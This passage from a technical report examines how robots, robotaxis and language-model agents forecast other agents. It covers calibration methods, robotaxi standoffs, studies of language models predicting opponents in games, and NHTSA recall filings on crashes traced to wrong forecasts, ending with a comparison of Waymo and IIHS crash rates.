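In the other tasks, ground robots and drones kept a formation among obstacles or tracked a moving target, and coverage stayed above 90% for both classes. Without the allowance κ, formation coverage fell below the target and more robots collided after the first update. When each robot updated its margin separately, coverage for drones in the formation task fell below 90% after the fifth update, which is good evidence that a team needs to calibrate together.

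The allowance can make the method slow. The formation test used κ values of 9.4 and 10.3. At these values, margins can shrink but not grow, and each update closes at most about a tenth of the gap between the margin and the measured quantile. If a batch contains errors larger than the current margin, the team must return to its starting margins.

The method also doesn't solve the narrow-gap problem. Its scores measured errors in the robots' models of forces and motion or in their estimates of a target's position, not errors in forecasts of a rival's plan. It assumes that robots cooperate and communicate reliably. To use it, competing robotaxi companies would have to exchange error data and agree on how strongly their cars affect one another.

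### Robotaxis that meet other robotaxis

The best-documented standoff happened in San Francisco on December 6, 2025. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reports that two empty Waymo cars made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street, and a third could not get past. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) adds that the third car appeared to have stopped when it sensed the other two. It looks as if the cars failed to forecast one another correctly, but Waymo gave no cause in its statement, and a perception or control error could also explain the contact.

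California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes two earlier blockages, based on social media posts. In April 2024, six Waymo cars blocked a highway on-ramp, and that November, four got stuck around a delivery van.

Different companies' cars can block each other too. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and stopped facing a Tesla robotaxi, while another Waymo waited behind the Tesla. The account rests on one passenger's posts. The incident is also weak evidence about forecasting, because the wrong turn started the standoff.

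In 2024, Waymo programmed its cars to honk when another car reversed too close to them. The company told Engadget that this worked well in the city, but that it hadn't expected so much honking in its own parking lots. The rule suited traffic with human drivers but caused frequent honking where many cars followed it.

During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, some stopped robotaxis blocked others. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo attributed delays to a backlog of requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights, so forecasting was probably not the main problem. An operator can resolve many standoffs between its own cars without better forecasts by having them exchange plans or follow a fixed priority rule.

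### Language models that forecast other agents

Language-model agents also have to predict what others will do, and researchers can easily test them in games. In *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), the models' first choice matched an expert Hanabi agent's move about 54% of the time, and their top five choices included it more than 90% of the time. Like best-of-K scores for paths, the top-five figure doesn't show whether the models gave the expert's move a sensible probability.

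An unfamiliar opponent seems harder to predict from its past moves than from a description. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to predict the probabilities of an opponent's actions. Its predictions improved when the researchers told it the opponent's type and settings, but got worse when it had to infer them from the history of play. The much stronger GPT-5.4 also predicted and chose better when it received correct beliefs about the opponent. Having it report its beliefs in more depth or keep its own notes did not consistently improve its forecasts from history. Newer models may do better.

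A good forecast helps only if the agent acts on it. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested language models in two simplified poker games and checked whether each action was a best response to the model's stated belief. Models did not follow their stated beliefs more often when those beliefs were more accurate. As Qwen's beliefs became less accurate, its actions matched them more often in one game and less often in the other.

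Evidence on calibration is especially limited. *Instrumenting Failure* evaluates beliefs by how far they are from the beliefs equilibrium play would imply. This does not test calibration, because a real opponent may not play the equilibrium.

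## Deployment incidents in which the forecast failed

Most evidence on forecast failures comes from simulators and recorded traffic. A few cases from public roads are also well documented, because a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must describe it to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a robotaxi, the resulting "recall" is usually a software update that the company has already installed. In several recall filings, companies attributed a crash to a wrong forecast of another road user's behavior.

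### Two early crashes

In February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, moved over within a wide lane to get around sandbags and hit the side of a passing bus. The planner had relied on a forecast that the bus would let the car in, and the test driver had expected the same. The car was moving at about 2 mph (3 km/h), and the crash caused no injuries. Google then changed the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles would yield less often.

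In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions. The forecaster therefore had no continuous track showing that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The wrong forecast was only one factor in the crash, and the NTSB named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

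### Drivers who did the unexpected

On June 3, 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise wrote that its software forecast a right turn, which would have brought the other car into the robotaxi's path. An emergency system, the reflexive planner, braked hard. But the other car then left the turn lane, went straight and hit the robotaxi's right rear side.

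The robotaxi had to stop before the two cars' paths met if the other car turned right, but get out of the intersection if it went straight. Stopping is a safe default when a car approaches a pedestrian at the kerb, but here it left the robotaxi in the way. The damage to the robotaxi's rear suggests that it would have cleared the other car's path if it had kept moving. The forecast also triggered the emergency braking, so the braking was not an independent fallback.

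The assumption that deployment resembles the data probably failed. A car in a right-turn lane usually turns right, and recordings probably contain few drivers who speed along such a lane and then go straight. The driver may also have swerved because the robotaxi stopped, which would make the swerve a reaction to the robotaxi's plan.

Cruise argued in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that its car had picked the option with the least potential for a serious collision, and said it filed the report at NHTSA's suggestion. The police found the other driver most at fault. Still, Cruise stopped all left turns of this kind and reduced its area of operation until it installed an update with better forecasts. It concluded that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash.

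Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem when its software predicted that a car would keep going and the car stopped instead. On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with the car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox described the defect as an "inaccurately confident prediction". When a car edges out of a driveway and then stops, the software may predict with too much confidence that the car will continue into the robotaxi's lane. Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash* quotes Zoox as saying that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, while the other car came to a full stop in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi was probably trying to pass behind the car, based on the prediction that it would keep going.

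Zoox's simulations reproduced the problem only above 40 mph, probably because of braking distance. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs 32 m to stop from 40 mph but only about 12 m from 25 mph. At lower speeds, a corrected forecast is more likely to arrive while the car can still stop.

By Zoox's own description, the forecast probabilities were wrong. The crash alone can't establish this, because even a calibrated forecaster sometimes mispredicts an outcome. Zoox did not publish the probability, and it described the other car inconsistently, as creeping forward in the filing and as "quickly approaching" in its public statement. High confidence would have been harder to justify if the car was creeping, because that behavior is more ambiguous.

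Zoox described the other driver as "fully yielding" to the robotaxi, so the driver apparently stopped in reaction to it. But drivers also yield to fast human-driven cars, and recordings should contain many such stops. The stop would be a plan-dependent shift only if the driver was responding to something unusual about the robotaxi's driving, such as how it slowed and steered.

### Vehicles that move in unusual ways

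On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The bus had pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, whose sensors detected both halves of the bus at first, until the rear half blocked their view of the front half. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software forecast that the hidden front half would keep moving and pull the rear half forward, but the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

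The car relied on its forecast of the bus's hidden front half over what its sensors could measure about the visible rear half. A following-distance rule like the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would have used the rear half's position and speed, so it would probably have made the car brake earlier. It might not have prevented the crash, since the gap may already have been short when the bus pulled out.

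Cruise introduced the fault in a software release on January 12, 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The company had changed its forecaster, and the new version's forecasts were wrong for articulated buses in this situation. These buses were on the same streets before the release, which suggests that the cause was not distribution shift, even though they are rare.

The clearest case of a forecaster failing on something unlike its data involved a tow truck and the vehicle behind it, which are also two bodies joined at a pivot. On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, the truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall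 Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo wrote that its software may incorrectly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that does not track behind the truck towing it.

The second collision also shows that Waymo's cars shared errors because they ran the same software. Human drivers make different mistakes, so after one hits the pickup, the next may well avoid it. Suppose one tow truck in 100,000 pulls its load at such an angle, and the software fails every time a car meets one. If failures were independent, two encounters with tow trucks in a row would both end in crashes only once in 10 billion pairs. But when several cars from the fleet meet the same unusual truck, all of them will hit it unless someone intervenes.

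Because the cars share errors, two crashes with the same truck are little more informative than one, and a confidence interval that treats every crash as independent will be too narrow. Identical software has the advantage that one correction protects every car, but the correction has to arrive before the next car meets the same hazard, and the Phoenix collisions were only minutes apart.

### Braking for a collision that was not coming

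A forecast that exaggerates danger can also lead to a crash. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test cars, each with a safety driver on board. Zoox described both crashes in its filing for a March 2025 recall. In Las Vegas, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly from behind and crossed from the left side of the car to the right, and the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked.

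According to Claims Journal (2025), the problem with cyclists arose when the Zoox car's light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Some caution was reasonable because the cyclist might cross the car's path, but Zoox itself called the response overcautious.

In the San Francisco crash, the forecast of a collision helped cause one. The motorcyclist would probably have passed if the car had kept its speed, but braking closed the gap. The software appears to have overestimated the probability of a collision. The step from forecast to collision risk also failed, because hard braking increased the danger from behind.

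Zoox long maintained that neither problem was a safety defect, because the situations were rare and the crashes minor. NHTSA examined Zoox's records of hard braking and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the company's cars had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. The agency closed its investigation after the recall, citing Zoox data that showed the problem had stopped after the update.

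### When the forecast was not the main problem

Reports sometimes attribute other failures to forecasting. TechCrunch's *Zoox issues software recall over lane crossings* (2025) describes both of Zoox's May 2025 recalls as being about predicting how other road users would move. One was the recall over the car at the driveway. The other followed a crash on May 8, when an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider.

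According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying next to a car that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s. This was a detection failure, because a forecaster cannot predict the path of someone the sensors have lost. Zoox's July 2026 recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), also concerned detection, because the cars might not detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes.

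On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had been hidden until the last moment and had minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo, then crossed quickly between that vehicle and a large SUV. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph (27 km/h).

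Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 1 second at 5 m/s² and 0.6 seconds at 8 m/s². If Waymo's account is right, the forecaster had roughly a second of her movement to work with, which was too little for any forecast of her path to prevent the crash.

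The planner could still have allowed for a person hidden from view. With the same braking, a car could stop from √(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph in the distance this one took to slow from 17 to 6 mph. At 15 mph, the limit in a school zone that ended about 12 m before the crash site, the car would probably have stopped just short of her. This is a rough estimate, because a slower car would also have arrived later.

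In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, given the school drop-off traffic, other children and a crossing guard nearby. If it was not, the failure was in accounting for the chance that some child would run out, as in the school-gate example, rather than in forecasting this child's path.

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo explains this behavior in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other agents intend to do. With this method, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and should move.

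A change to the forecaster therefore triggered the failure, but the main error was in what the software inferred the car should do. Drivers must wait for a school bus with flashing red lights even if their car is in its way, so a perfect forecast of the bus driver's intentions would not have justified leaving. Waymo therefore made staying stopped take priority over getting out of the way.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from the fault but no collisions. It installed the remedy across its fleet by mid-November 2025, yet a year later NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations under review happened after the update. They may have other causes, which the investigation is meant to establish. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*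 (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That suggests improvement, although a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, because vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. These faults seem to involve interpreting closures and instructions more than forecasting anyone's path. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) notes that California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier.

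The 2026 case closest to a forecast failure involves Avride, which tests automated cars with a human operator on board. NHTSA opened an investigation in May, citing 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride wrote that its cars could merge or veer into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there, sometimes too suddenly for the operator to prevent a crash. Avride described the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence".

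That wording resembles Zoox's but concerns the car's own maneuver. The software may have forecast that the other vehicle would make room, or given the other vehicle too little weight. Avride's fix limited sideways maneuvers and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. Such a rule can help in either case, so we can't tell from the fix which one occurred.

### Fixes for one scenario at a time

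The table lists the five recalls that involved a wrong forecast. The last column is an interpretation, since the companies did not describe the failures in these terms.

| Case | Vehicles affected | Time from crash to complete update | Assumption that probably failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | 80 | 33 days | Deployment resembles the data |
| Cruise, articulated bus | 300 | 2 days | The probabilities are right |
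| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | 32 days | Deployment resembles the data |
| Zoox, car at a driveway | 270 | 9 days | The probabilities are right |
| Zoox, hard braking | 258 | About 6 months | The probabilities are right; bounds on forecast error carry over to collisions |

Most of these fixes were fast for the car industry, where owners often have to bring their vehicles to a dealer. The companies also limited the risk in the meantime. After the Las Vegas crash, for example, Zoox paused all driverless operations for two days, then kept its robotaxis off routes with speeds above 40 mph until the update was ready.

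Each fix addressed a narrow situation, such as an articulated vehicle whose rear half hides its front half. Cruise and Zoox used analysis or simulation to show that the new software handled the scenario that had led to the crash. These results are good evidence that the software would avoid an exact repeat, but little evidence that it would handle the next unusual vehicle. Cruise's correction for buses could not have helped Waymo nine months later, and even within one company, a rule for articulated buses might not cover a pickup towed at an angle.

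Frequent software updates also carry risk. Both the bus crash and the school-bus violations followed software releases that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. In each case, the fault spread across the fleet before the company found it. A company that releases a fix within two days has little time to check whether the fix makes forecasts worse elsewhere.

### How much the filings can show

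Manufacturers write the recall filings and have legal and commercial reasons to describe defects narrowly. Cruise left the field for the cause unanswered in both of its filings, and Waymo did the same in its filing on the towed pickup, although all three filings describe the wrong forecast elsewhere. None of the filings on forecast failures gives the forecast probabilities, the alternatives the planner considered or when a correct forecast would have prevented the crash. The NTSB's report on Uber's crash in Tempe traced the changing classifications second by second. Without similar detail, any judgment about which assumption failed in each recall is uncertain.

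Near misses are mostly absent from public records. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA under a standing order, but a wrong forecast leaves no public record if another driver compensates for it. The order also doesn't cover some collisions, including one of the four that NHTSA linked to Zoox's braking.

The companies do keep records of incidents that do not end in a crash. Avride reviewed near-miss records and cases where its operators took over, but published neither. In its recall over lane crossings, Zoox found 62 instances in just over three months and no collisions, according to TechCrunch. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation after a single incident. The agency thought it highly likely that there had been others, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

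Most filings also lack the denominator needed to calculate a crash rate. Cruise's report on the left turn is an exception, with one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless turns, or about 8 per million. The true rate is very uncertain because there was only one crash. The 95% confidence interval (exact Poisson) is roughly 0.2 to 45 crashes per million turns.

If a robotaxi made one such turn every two miles, this cause alone would produce between 0.1 and 23 crashes per million miles. Human drivers have about 4 police-reportable crashes of all kinds per million miles, so the robotaxi's rate from these turns could be anywhere from negligible to unacceptable.

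Fleet-wide crash rates are much more precise. The table compares Waymo's latest figures, which the company computed itself, with those from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers. The IIHS rates come from Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*.

| | Waymo's figures | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | Nearly 50 million, through December 2024 |
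| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough that people would typically report them to police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

Waymo also calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, about 3 instead of about 58. This comparison depends on the human benchmark, which Waymo adjusted for the areas where its cars drive and for unreported injury crashes. The company left out freeways. It publishes the data so that others can check the result. The agreement with IIHS, which found 81% fewer injury crashes, makes a large error in Waymo's favor less likely.

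IIHS's sample was small, however. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that only 64 of the crashes IIHS counted happened in driverless operation. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also argues that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. The IIHS study, Waymo's study and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) all use crash reports that the operators submit to NHTSA, so an omission in those reports would affect all three.

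These rates are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on similar streets, but they don't measure how well the cars forecast. A car that forecasts poorly can still have few crashes if it brakes early, keeps large margins or benefits from other drivers' caution. The rates also cover only Waymo, not Zoox or Avride.

By Waymo's count, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where forecasts of crossing traffic matter most. The reduction was only 48% for front-to-rear crashes, which made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Unexpected braking could be one reason, as in the Zoox crashes, but the count does not distinguish which car hit the other from behind. The evidence on rear-end collisions is mixed, as IIHS found a larger reduction of 91%, perhaps because it counted different crashes.

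Waymo's total also includes miles driven under many different versions of its software. At two million miles a week, a fleet covers 20 million miles in ten weeks, the time between Cruise's faulty release and its crash with the bus. That is about 7% of Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so a new fault could go unnoticed in the overall rate for months.
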